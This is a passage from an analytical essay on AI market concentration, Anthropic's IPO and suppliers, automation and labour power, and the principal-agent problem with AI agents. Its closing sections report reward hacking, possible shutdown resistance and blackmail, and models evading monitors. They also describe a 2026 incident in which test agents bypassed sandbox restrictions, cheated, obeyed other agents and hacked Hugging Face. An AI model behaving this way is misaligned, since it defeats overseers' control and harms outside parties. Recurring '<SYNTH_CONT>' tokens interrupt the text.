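How many developers survive depends on whether the cost of developing a model or the size of the market grows faster. Suppose a developer keeps 85 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of serving customers, as Tom's Hardware estimates Anthropic did in the first half of 2026. If a competitive model costs $12 billion a year to develop, the developer needs about $14 billion in sales to cover that cost, and a $60 billion market can support four such firms. If the development cost then triples while the market only doubles, each firm needs about $42 billion in sales,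 and the $120 billion market can support only two.

Scarce chips and electricity add to this advantage. Anthropic usually orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and a newcomer without the credit to do so has to pay more for compute at short notice, if it can get any. User data can help the leaders too, since a developer can see from customers' conversations where its model fails. OpenAI might learn from around a billion users.

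AI that speeds up its maker's research could be a stronger force than any of these. A developer with the best model can use it to build the next one while rivals work with weaker models. According to Rijo, Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. If most of that acceleration stays inside the company, a three-month lead could grow instead of disappearing.

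Korinek and Vipra also worry about vertical integration, where one company operates at several stages of production. Google designs chips, rents them out, trains its own models and puts those models into products that people already use. It could charge a rival developer more for compute than it charges itself.

### Why the leaders are not yet secure

Compute alone does not determine which companies lead in AI. Amazon and Microsoft own enormous amounts of it, but their models are not as strong as Google's, and Epoch AI describes their internal laboratories as much less advanced than those of Google and Meta. Anthropic, meanwhile, became a leader using rented machines.

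The company with the best model also changes often, and customers who can switch every few months are hard to exploit. thezvi attributes part of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to Claude models that users disliked and to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By late October he thought Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI's next release.

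Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the leading companies can charge. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That lead is too short to protect a developer from competition for long, though it could matter much more if AI were accelerating its own development.

Prices have fallen as well. Anthropic says a task costs about 40 per cent less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, because the new model has a lower price and is more efficient. But it also says it preserved its profit margins, so the lower price doesn't prove that competition was reducing its profits.

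Competition between models weakens the owners of compute much less. A hospital that replaces Claude with an open-weight model still needs machines to run it, and may rent them from Amazon.

### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic has committed roughly $900 billion to suppliers, and the table shows five of the largest. The sums for Google and Amazon come from the final prospectus, as reported in Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). The others come from the filing of 26 October. *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (Hindustan Times, 2026) gives the same sums for Broadcom and SpaceX, based on the November amendment.

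| Supplier | Commitment | Period | When Anthropic can leave early | Other ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2bn | Five-year leases | Only after a default | Shareholder, supports its chip loans |
| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract | Owns 13.4%, sells Claude, competes |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 | Competes |
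| Amazon | At least $110bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract | Owns 14.6%, sells Claude, competes |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to May 2033 | If Microsoft breaks the contract or doesn't deliver | Shareholder, sells Claude, competes |

Anthropic runs its work on four families of chips, which should make it easier to replace a supplier. But the Broadcom leases are for Google's TPUs, so Anthropic's two largest commitments both rely on Google's designs. Anthropic expects to pay another $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity delivered between 2028 and 2031, which would bring the total for these chips above $400 billion. The company also warns about its dependence on TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of advanced chips, according to NDTV Profit. A war or an earthquake in Taiwan could hurt Anthropic and its suppliers at the same time.

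Some suppliers also help Anthropic pay them. In one arrangement, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while Broadcom backs the debt. Semafor compares this kind of support to parents cosigning the lease on a child's first apartment. Hindustan Times reports that the first such deal raised $35 billion and that Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion in October.

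Suppliers, including Google and AMD, also bought shares in the private sale that accompanied the public offering. Google paid about $10 billion, equal to about seven months of its minimum rent under the cloud contract. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google had already promised Anthropic up to $20 billion in financing, and that the purchase reduced the remaining amount to $10 billion. AMD's $2.5 billion purchase also counted towards an earlier promise. Nearly half of the $26 billion private sale was therefore money that Anthropic might have received later anyway.

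### What a supplier could demand

A contract that Anthropic can't cancel also gives it some protection, because a supplier that stopped delivering would be breaking the agreement. Google can insist on its minimum payment but can't simply threaten to remove the machines if Anthropic refuses a new demand. Google has more power when Anthropic wants extra capacity, more financing or a new contract.

SpaceX will have more bargaining power from early 2027, when either side can end its computing agreement with Anthropic on 90 days' notice. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. If the same capacity cost $4.3 billion a month elsewhere, SpaceX could demand up to $1.2 billion more a month before leaving became cheaper for Anthropic. If no other supplier had enough machines, the most SpaceX could charge would depend on the sales and research Anthropic would lose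 without them.

In May 2026, when the agreement covered $1.25 billion a month, Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX might want its machines back if compute became very scarce, but would give Anthropic a reasonable way out, as Reuters' *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six-month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* reports. The agreement has since grown despite his public criticism of Claude, which IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) describes.

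SpaceX would also lose a lot of revenue by ending its rental agreement with Anthropic. SpaceX's AI business took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, and Anthropic's full rent would be about $9.3 billion a quarter. The threat to end the agreement becomes more believable if Musk finds other tenants or needs the machines to train Grok.

Cloud companies can also put pressure on Anthropic through its sales. About 44 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The three companies keep a fee, and Anthropic warns that they can see its prices and may favour their own models. They could also raise their fees or list Claude below a competing product.

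Anthropic told investors that its business could suffer if suppliers "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" its access to compute, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The company is moving towards dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly, which should reduce its dependence on cloud companies but not on chipmakers. Zinner notes that suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic.

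A supplier's other interests could lead it to press for a model's early release. Amazon collects its minimum payment even if Anthropic waits, but it loses marketplace fees and its Anthropic shares may fall in value. Google has the same concerns, but it also gains if Anthropic's customers switch to Gemini. If a delay cost Anthropic $1 billion in profit and half of that went to Google, Google would lose $134 million as a shareholder but gain $500 million as a competitor, so it would have little reason to complain.

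### The founders' and investors' fortunes

Each of Anthropic's seven founders kept between 237 million and 241 million shares after the listing, according to Financial Express. At the offer price of $83, each stake was worth about $20 billion. Every $10 move in the share price changes the value of each stake by about $2.4 billion. Each founder also sold about 3.4 million shares for roughly $280 million. If the founders keep their promise to give away 80 per cent of their equity, each will have about $4 billion left at the offer price.

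The cloud companies gained much more. Lichtenberg estimates that Amazon and Google had paid about $51 billion for Anthropic shares worth $308 billion at the offer price, a paper gain of roughly $260 billion. Amazon also holds notes that it could convert into more shares under certain conditions. If it converted all of them, it would own 23.6 per cent of the company.

Several investment firms bought their stakes while Anthropic was still private. Before the listing, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported that Menlo Ventures had invested about $1 billion for a stake worth more than $14 billion, and that ICONIQ Capital had invested $6 billion for a stake worth about $17 billion. These are press estimates, since the prospectus doesn't name most investors holding less than 5 per cent of the company.

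Founders and financiers share this wealth with Anthropic's employees, who also hold valuable shares, and with the millions of shareholders in Amazon and Google, many of them saving for a pension. But according to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households own close to nine tenths of the shares that households hold. Most of the gains that reach the public through the stock market therefore go to people who already have money.

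### If machines replace labour

Economists divide a country's income between labour (wages) and capital (profits, rent and interest). For most of the last century, labour's share in rich countries was roughly 60 to 70 per cent. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that AI and robots could push capital's share towards 100 per cent.

Trammell and Patel start from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save and reinvest much of what they earn. Piketty's critics replied that this process limits itself, because the return on capital falls and wages rise as capital accumulates. If a workshop has more sewing machines than tailors, another machine adds little, while another tailor is valuable. Trammell and Patel think this reply was probably right about the past, but they expect it to fail once a machine can do the tailor's job too. If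 a robot can sew as well as a tailor for $5 an hour, no employer will pay the tailor much more than that for the same work.

The disagreement depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage by which firms increase capital per worker when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of capital. In a standard model, if capital receives 40 per cent of income and capital per worker then quadruples, the ratio of capital's income to labour's becomes (2/3) × 4^((σ−1)/σ).

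| Elasticity of substitution | Capital's share afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 57% |
| No limit (machines can replace workers completely) | 73% |

Accumulating machines mainly helps workers when σ is below 1 and owners when it is above 1. If machines replace workers completely, capital's share approaches 100 per cent as machines accumulate.

Trammell and Patel add that complete automation would make inequality depend almost entirely on who owns capital. The rich save a larger share of their income and can invest in promising private companies that are closed to ordinary savers. Anthropic's listing lets the public invest in one such company, but only after the early investors made most of their gains. Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, applied internationally so that owners can't avoid it by moving their wealth abroad.

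#### The economists' objections

Most evidence puts σ below 1. Chirinko, surveying the research in 2008, favoured values between 0.4 and 0.6, which imply that more capital raises labour's share of income. Trammell and Patel can reply that those studies measured tools that still needed workers. We can't tell from old data what happens when a machine needs nobody, but given those data, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that this point is near.

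Aghion, Jones and Jones explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) how a few remaining human tasks could keep labour's share of income high. Suppose a hospital visit requires $90 of machine work and $10 of a nurse's time. If better AI cuts the machine cost to $1, the nurse's part of the bill rises from 10 to 91 per cent. People may also prefer a human nurse or teacher even when a machine is as capable. This argument weakens as machines take over the remaining tasks, unless people will pay a great deal for human company.

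Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If the economy quadrupled while labour's share dropped from 60 to 20 per cent, total wages would rise by a third. Capital's income would be eight times as high, so inequality would still increase enormously.

Competition could also pass much of the gain to customers. If many firms can copy a useful robot, its price falls towards the cost of making it, and the inventor's profit doesn't last. Owners of things that are harder to copy, such as land, power stations or a model far ahead of its rivals, would keep more of the gain. So a country could have a very high capital share even if its AI industry isn't concentrated, with thousands of competing firms.

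Anthropic is an example of a business with few workers and a lot of capital. It had about $6.6 million in revenue per employee in the year to September, and it spent about 57% of its revenue on compute in the first nine months of 2026. But one fast-growing firm is poor evidence for an entire economy, and some of its compute spending pays wages at chip factories and building sites.

### What concentration does to safety

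Developers might race less if there were fewer of them. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed, though Polborn's model implies the opposite. Owning shares in a rival could also slightly weaken the incentive to race. When Google takes $100 of profit from Anthropic, it loses $13.40 through its own stake. It still gains $86.60, so it has plenty of reason to compete.

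A small industry is also easier to supervise. A regulator with 60 inspectors could place ten at each of six developers, but only one at each of sixty. Concentrated compute helps too, because a very large training run needs thousands of chips, and five companies own most of the supply. A government could ask those companies to report such runs, but it would have to stop Google or Amazon from using the reports to study their cloud customers' plans.

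Concentration creates a serious risk of shared failures. Suppose each AI supplier has a 5 per cent chance a year of a fault that disables every hospital it serves. If one supplier serves all the hospitals, there is a 5 per cent chance of losing them all. If four independent suppliers each serve a quarter, the average number of disabled hospitals is the same, but the chance that all four suppliers fail in the same year is one in 160,000. Patients can usually go elsewhere when one hospital in four closes. Having several suppliers helps less if they train their models in similar ways or rent machines in the same data centre.

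Large developers can also influence their regulators. They employ many of the experts a government needs, and a few firms can more easily agree on what to ask for than hundreds can. Their debts also protect them. If a regulator stopped Anthropic from selling its models for a long period, the suppliers and lenders it has promised to pay might share the losses and so have reason to oppose the order. Lina Khan opened an inquiry into cloud companies' AI investments when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. According to Lichtenberg, she told Axios that the companies' stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that worried regulators.

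Korinek and Vipra warn that more powerful AI could turn market concentration into an unprecedented accumulation of power by a few companies. At present, customers can switch developers, and governments can threaten one developer without losing access to AI. Those options would disappear if one firm used its own models to get years ahead of its competitors.

In its dispute with Anthropic, the US Department of Defense could turn to OpenAI, which was ready to take Anthropic's place. Competition kept a private company from deciding what the military could have, but it also meant that Anthropic's refusal did little to limit what the military could do with AI.

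## What owners need from their workers

Besides chips and cash, an AI company needs people to write its code, run its data centres and keep its secrets. Those people can refuse a task, strike, resign or tell outsiders what they have seen. They can use this power to block a dangerous project or directors who want more caution.

### Exit, voice and the cost of a refusal

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two ways people respond when their organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Managers listen to complaints more carefully when they think the complainers might leave. But if leaving is very easy, the people who care most may go first, leaving nobody to complain. Loyalty keeps some of them there longer.

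Workers' bargaining power is what they can obtain or prevent because the owner would lose if they refused or left. Suppose twenty engineers run a model that brings in $60 million a month. If one leaves, her colleagues cover most of her work, and the owner loses $0.5 million a month until she is replaced. If all twenty leave, the model stops running. The table shows the owner's total loss in millions of dollars.

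| Who leaves | Replacement takes four months | Replacement takes one week |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer | 2 | 0.1 |
| All twenty | 240 | 14 |

If the engineers want a safety test that would cost the owner $100 million, the owner gains by agreeing only if all twenty would otherwise quit and their skills are so scarce that replacing them would take months. A machine that could take over their work within a week would reduce the value of their threat to quit by about 94 per cent, even if the owner never used it.

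The owner also has to believe the threat to resign. An engineer who would lose $5 million in shares by leaving probably won't leave over one test, but might if a rival has made an equally good offer.

### The OpenAI letter of 2023

OpenAI's staff were in an unusually strong position when the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying that they might resign unless the board brought him back and then stepped down. Few other people knew how to train a frontier model, so OpenAI could not have replaced them quickly. Employees could leave at little risk because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and signing the letter became safer as more of their colleagues signed.

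Many employees also had money at stake. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company had collapsed.

Workers therefore defeated a board whose job was to put the company's mission ahead of profit. The dispute was not about a safety test, but staff could use the same threat against directors who wanted to delay a profitable release. A large share sale would give staff a reason to do so.

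### When staff ask for restraint

In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage with AI. About a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it then promised not to develop AI for weapons. AI researchers were scarce, and giving way to them cost Google little. According to internal emails that reporters obtained, Google had hoped the work would eventually bring in $250 million a year, which was less than 0.2 per cent of its revenue in 2018.

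The victory did not last. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it withdrew its promise about weapons.

During Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI made a deal with the department anyway. The signers were well under 1 per cent of the two companies' combined staff, and Anthropic's experience had just shown that a company could lose a very large customer by refusing.

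A large company usually loses little work when one employee resigns, but the resignation can give outsiders information. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested and become his to keep. Giving them up made his warning more believable, and the warning made headlines around the world. Dario Amodei published his first essay on pacing within about a week, but he gave other reasons for writing it, so the timing is weak evidence that Coxon influenced him.

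Resignations can also leave a company less careful. Suppose 30 of its 100 researchers would insist on a long test. If 20 of those 30 leave and only two of their replacements share their view, the company will have only 12 who would insist on it.

Anthropic began with a departure of this kind. Its seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, according to former employees who spoke to Nolan. They took those concerns with them to a company they controlled, but that company also became a powerful competitor to OpenAI.

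### A letter from many companies at once

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signers on the first day. Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 by 2 August.

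A week before the statement, OpenAI had revealed that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The letter is a poor test of what workers can force owners to do, because the signers were asking the government for help and their employers largely agreed with them. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI issued a supportive statement, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

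But the letter did bring together people who would have to cooperate for a refusal to succeed. If engineers at one developer refuse to build a more powerful model, its rivals can still build one. A refusal by engineers at every leading developer would slow them all, much like the common rule in Gan's model. More than a thousand people have now agreed on a request, though agreeing to stop work would be much harder.

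### What shares do to employees

By NPR's figures, Anthropic's employees hold shares worth $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. If that total includes the seven founders' stakes, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million. Recent recruits probably have much less than early ones.

An employee with $17 million in shares would lose $850,000 if a delay lowered the share price by 5 per cent. She may still think the delay is right, but she has a personal reason to hope the tests are unnecessary. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told NPR that so many new multimillionaires would raise "the temperature and egos and sense of stakes".

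An employee who resigns keeps the shares that have already vested, so shares make resigning expensive only until they vest. Anthropic also let employees other than the founders sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading. The employee with $17 million could have raised $1.7 million before tax, enough to live on for years. The listing therefore made it easier for her to resign on principle, but it also gave her a reason not to ask for a delay if she stayed.

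### Who is allowed to tell

One employee can reveal that a company skipped a test, even if she is easy to replace and no colleague supports her. Companies use confidentiality agreements to prevent such disclosures. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened to take back departing employees' vested shares unless they promised never to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the shares he was risking made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. After the report, OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the promise.

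The following month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection from retaliation. They said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They also pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts. If no law requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, an employee who reports a skipped test may not be protected.

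California closed part of this gap with a law that took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the developer has broken another law. A catastrophe means an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only if they report to the authorities or to a suitable person inside the company. This law does not protect salespeople, for example, or researchers who go to a newspaper.

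Anthropic's listing gave its staff another protection, because US law forbids a listed company from punishing employees who report that it has misled its shareholders. A false claim about safety tests could count as misleading them if it mattered to investors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can also pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in a large case. On a $200 million penalty, an informant could receive $20 million to $60 million, possibly more than her shares were worth.

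### If nobody needs the workers

AI companies pay their researchers well because they need them. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the same reasoning to whole societies. Their argument has four premises:

1. Companies and governments invest in ordinary people because those people bring them profits and taxes, or can remove them from power.
2. AI will become able to do almost all paid work better and more cheaply than people.
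3. Companies and governments will then get their income from AI, so educating or employing people will bring them no return.
4. People who earn nothing and have no work to withhold will have little power to demand a share.

Drago and Laine conclude that powerful organisations will stop investing in most people unless someone changes the organisations' incentives. They call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the theory that countries rich in oil or minerals are often governed badly.

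History gives the first premise some support. Drago and Laine cite research on early weapons. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and this elite held power. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the need for educated workers and willing soldiers gave modern governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

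The second premise is a forecast. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year. They expect firms to stop hiring beginners before dismissing anyone, and then to replace more senior staff as AI improves. Robots would take over physical work later.

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a broader argument. They say people keep economies and governments working in their interest both deliberately, through votes, strikes and choices about what to buy, and unintentionally, because neither can function unless people take part. A government that orders its police to attack a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, and an automated force would remove that worry.

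Drago and Laine mainly fear that a small group of people will control AI and neglect everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues think even that group might lose control. They argue that a company that insisted on having people make its decisions could lose to one that left them to AI, so its owner would have to give up control to stay in business. They also argue that losing control in one area makes it harder to keep in others, since companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing politics.

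### Whether oil states are a good comparison

Some governments are already funded by oil and depend little on their citizens' work. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

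Eibl and Hertog (*From rents to welfare*, 2023) attribute the difference to the threats that rulers faced. Oman's rulers fought rebels in the 1960s and 1970s and used welfare to win over the population. Using data from many countries, Eibl and Hertog found that such threats led to more welfare in oil-rich states, but apparently only if the rebels wanted to take over the central government. This supports the part of the first premise about people who can remove a ruler, and it means that a government may look after people whose labour it doesn't need. Drago and Laine reply that surveillance and armed drones could make future rebellions hopeless.

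Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo followed countries over long periods, some from 1800. They found no link between greater reliance on resources and authoritarian rule, and many of their calculations suggested a benefit to democracy.

In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross examined the same data and found that the relationship had changed. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it. They attribute the change to governments taking over oil profits in the 1970s that foreign companies had kept until then.

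Private companies keep most of the profit from AI today, as they did with oil before the 1970s. If Andersen and Ross are right, government dependence on AI revenue would increase the danger to democracy. Their data can't show what happens when the companies become powerful enough to influence elections.

Their finding also concerns dictatorships that failed to become democratic, not democracies that collapsed. Smith and Waldner suggest in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the curse may exist only at certain times and in certain places. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and remained democracies. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it now has a national fund worth over $300,000 per person. The comparison is therefore much more worrying for people who live under a dictator than for citizens of an established democracy.

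AI could still be worse than oil in one important respect. Oil states need people to run the wells, staff the ministries and serve in the army, and AI might eventually replace all of them.

### Votes, customers and taxes

People who lose their jobs keep the right to vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues that people can still elect representatives and regulate AI. Retired people are an encouraging example. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies on average spend more on public pensions than on education. But pensioners have allies among workers, who expect to retire too. Kulveit and colleagues warn that elections could continue while politicians left more and more decisions to AI.

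Companies also need customers with incomes. Suppose a thousand equal firms employ everyone, and workers divide their spending evenly among the firms. If one firm replaces staff earning $100 million with machines that cost $20 million, it saves $80 million and loses only $0.1 million in sales. If all the firms do the same, each saves $80 million but loses $100 million in sales, unless others make up the lost spending. Each firm has reason to replace its workers even if every firm ends up worse off. Drago and Laine think others would make up the spending, because rich owners have expensive ambitions and companies can sell to one another.

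Some jobs may always need a person. Drago and Laine accept that parents will want human teachers, but they doubt anyone will have a reason to pay for the schools. Parents with money would pay, so this reply works only if most people have already lost their income. If a few essential tasks still required people, the workers who did them could become very powerful. For example, a strike by the last hundred engineers who could repair a power grid would hurt the grid's owner far more than a strike by ten thousand clerks whom software could replace.

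Governments could also tax AI and share the proceeds. *Position* (2026) argues that they should tax AI by the token, and pass the tax before they lose their reason to care about citizens. Such a tax wouldn't raise much yet. Even if the US government had taken all of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026, it could have given each American adult only about $130. But the government could set the rate now, while voters still have bargaining power as workers, and collect more as the industry grows. Drago and Laine worry that countries would keep such taxes low to avoid falling behind their rivals.

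Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the decline worse but ignore organised resistance that could slow it, such as protests and new political movements. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect companies' growing wealth and influence to weaken it. History supports his objection, since people have often fought over new technology and changed how societies used it. But they usually did so while employers still needed their labour, so past successes may be a poor guide to a fully automated economy.

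### What AI has replaced so far

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and the figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But according to Help Net Security, people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

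An independent test had less favourable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are thin evidence, but they suggest that developers still need people who can recognise good research. Those people may gain bargaining power for a while, because each can direct more work.

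Outside the AI companies, the clearest sign that AI is replacing workers is lower employment among the young. Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement. The gap among young workers fits Drago and Laine's prediction that firms will start by hiring fewer beginners. But higher interest rates and the end of the technology industry's hiring boom could also explain part of it, since many exposed jobs are in software.

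Other studies have found much smaller effects. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records, and found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of American jobs was not changing unusually fast. Both studies used data from before the strongest AI agents of 2026. They also covered broader groups of workers, so they could have missed a change that mainly affected beginners.

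None of this research tests whether governments invest less in people once they need them less. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

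## What owners need from the AI systems that replace workers

An insurer that replaces its claims handlers with AI agents no longer has to fear a strike, but it still needs the agents to keep working and follow its instructions. Outsiders can affect both: the developer can change the model, a cloud company can stop renting out the machines it runs on, and a government can order the developer to switch the model off.

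In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals. Both models stayed off for every customer for 18 days, until the government lifted its controls, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Suppose the insurer saves $36 million a year by using agents and loses $2 million for each day without them. An 18-day shutdown would cost it a year's savings. A strike could cost as much, but the insurer could end it by offering better pay, and it has nothing similar to offer a government.

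An open-weight model on the insurer's own machines would be much harder for outsiders to switch off. But the insurer would still depend on whoever trained the model, because it can't fully check how the model will behave.

### An employee and an AI system compared

Long before AI, owners faced what economists call the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone or something that acts for you to do what you want when you cannot watch everything.

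Suppose an employee can save herself $5,000 worth of work by signing off on a safety check she never did, and her manager would catch her one time in twenty. The threat of dismissal deters her only if losing the job would cost her more than $100,000. This is one reason firms pay some staff more than they could earn elsewhere. Many people would do the check anyway, because they think it is right or because a colleague might notice.

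An AI system has no salary to lose. Instead, its developer rewards it during training so that it tends to behave well later without any threat. But a model can learn to earn the reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking.

| | Employee | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Works for wages that she could lose | Gets no wage, so the developer has to shape its behaviour in training |
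| Dismissal | Fears losing her income | Has no income to lose, and might resist replacement |
| Conscience | Comes mostly from her life outside the firm | Comes from training, so the developer can change it |
| Copying | Differs from her colleagues | Shares most of its faults with every copy |
| Speed | Usually needs days or weeks to do great harm | May need only minutes or hours |
| Motives | Owner can only judge what she says and does | Owner can also read its written reasoning and some of its internal activity |

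Threatening an AI system with dismissal could even make matters worse. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that models might "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Replacing workers with copies of one AI model raises the risk that nearly the whole workforce will misbehave at once. If one employee in a hundred would fake a safety check, a firm with 1,000 employees has about ten who would and 990 who might report them. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a model would fake a check, a firm running 1,000 copies of it probably has none that would, but there is a 1 per cent chance that nearly all of them would.

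Owners' best new tool is inspecting a model's reasoning, which no employer can do with a person. Inspection isn't fully reliable, because models increasingly recognise tests and some have become better at evading monitors.

### What self-interest gives the owner

An AI agent that ignores instructions is a poor replacement for a worker, so owners have a commercial reason to pay for research into controlling agents. This research protects the company's own computers, money and secrets, unlike tests of whether a model would help someone make biological weapons.

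An obedient system is safe for other people only if its owner gives it safe orders. A perfectly controlled agent would serve a fraudster better than an unreliable one. Ordinary owners may also give orders that hurt others, such as telling an agent to find every legal way to reject insurance claims.

Competition can also outweigh the owner's interest in control. Consider again the $20 trillion disaster that would wipe out a $1 trillion firm. Halving a 1 per cent chance of it was worth $5 billion to the firm. If the work needed to do that took two months and each month's delay cost $1 billion, the firm would do it. If a rival's release raised the cost of delay to $4 billion a month, the work would cost the firm $8 billion, more than the $5 billion it was worth. The firm would then release its system without doing the work, and society would lose protection worth $100 billion.

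### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work without internet access, and on most tasks without contacting one another. They got round both restrictions, set up a message board and searched other companies' computers for answers. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. Over the following week they broke into OpenAI's own research systems.

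OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack partly to agents persisting with tasks they could not solve. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already found the required answer by cheating, but they kept going because they believed the test also checked how they had found it. The test did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

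This looks more like a salesman faking sales to meet a target than like a rebellion. But the agents also took instructions from one another. One hesitated because it had no permission to attack a real company, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. An employer would be just as alarmed by an employee who robbed a shop because a stranger told her to.

Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. One unreleased model carried out most of the attack, so copies of the same model probably made different choices. The firm with 1,000 copies may therefore see more varied behavior than a simple calculation suggests. It could not rely on the refusals, though, because the attack succeeded anyway.

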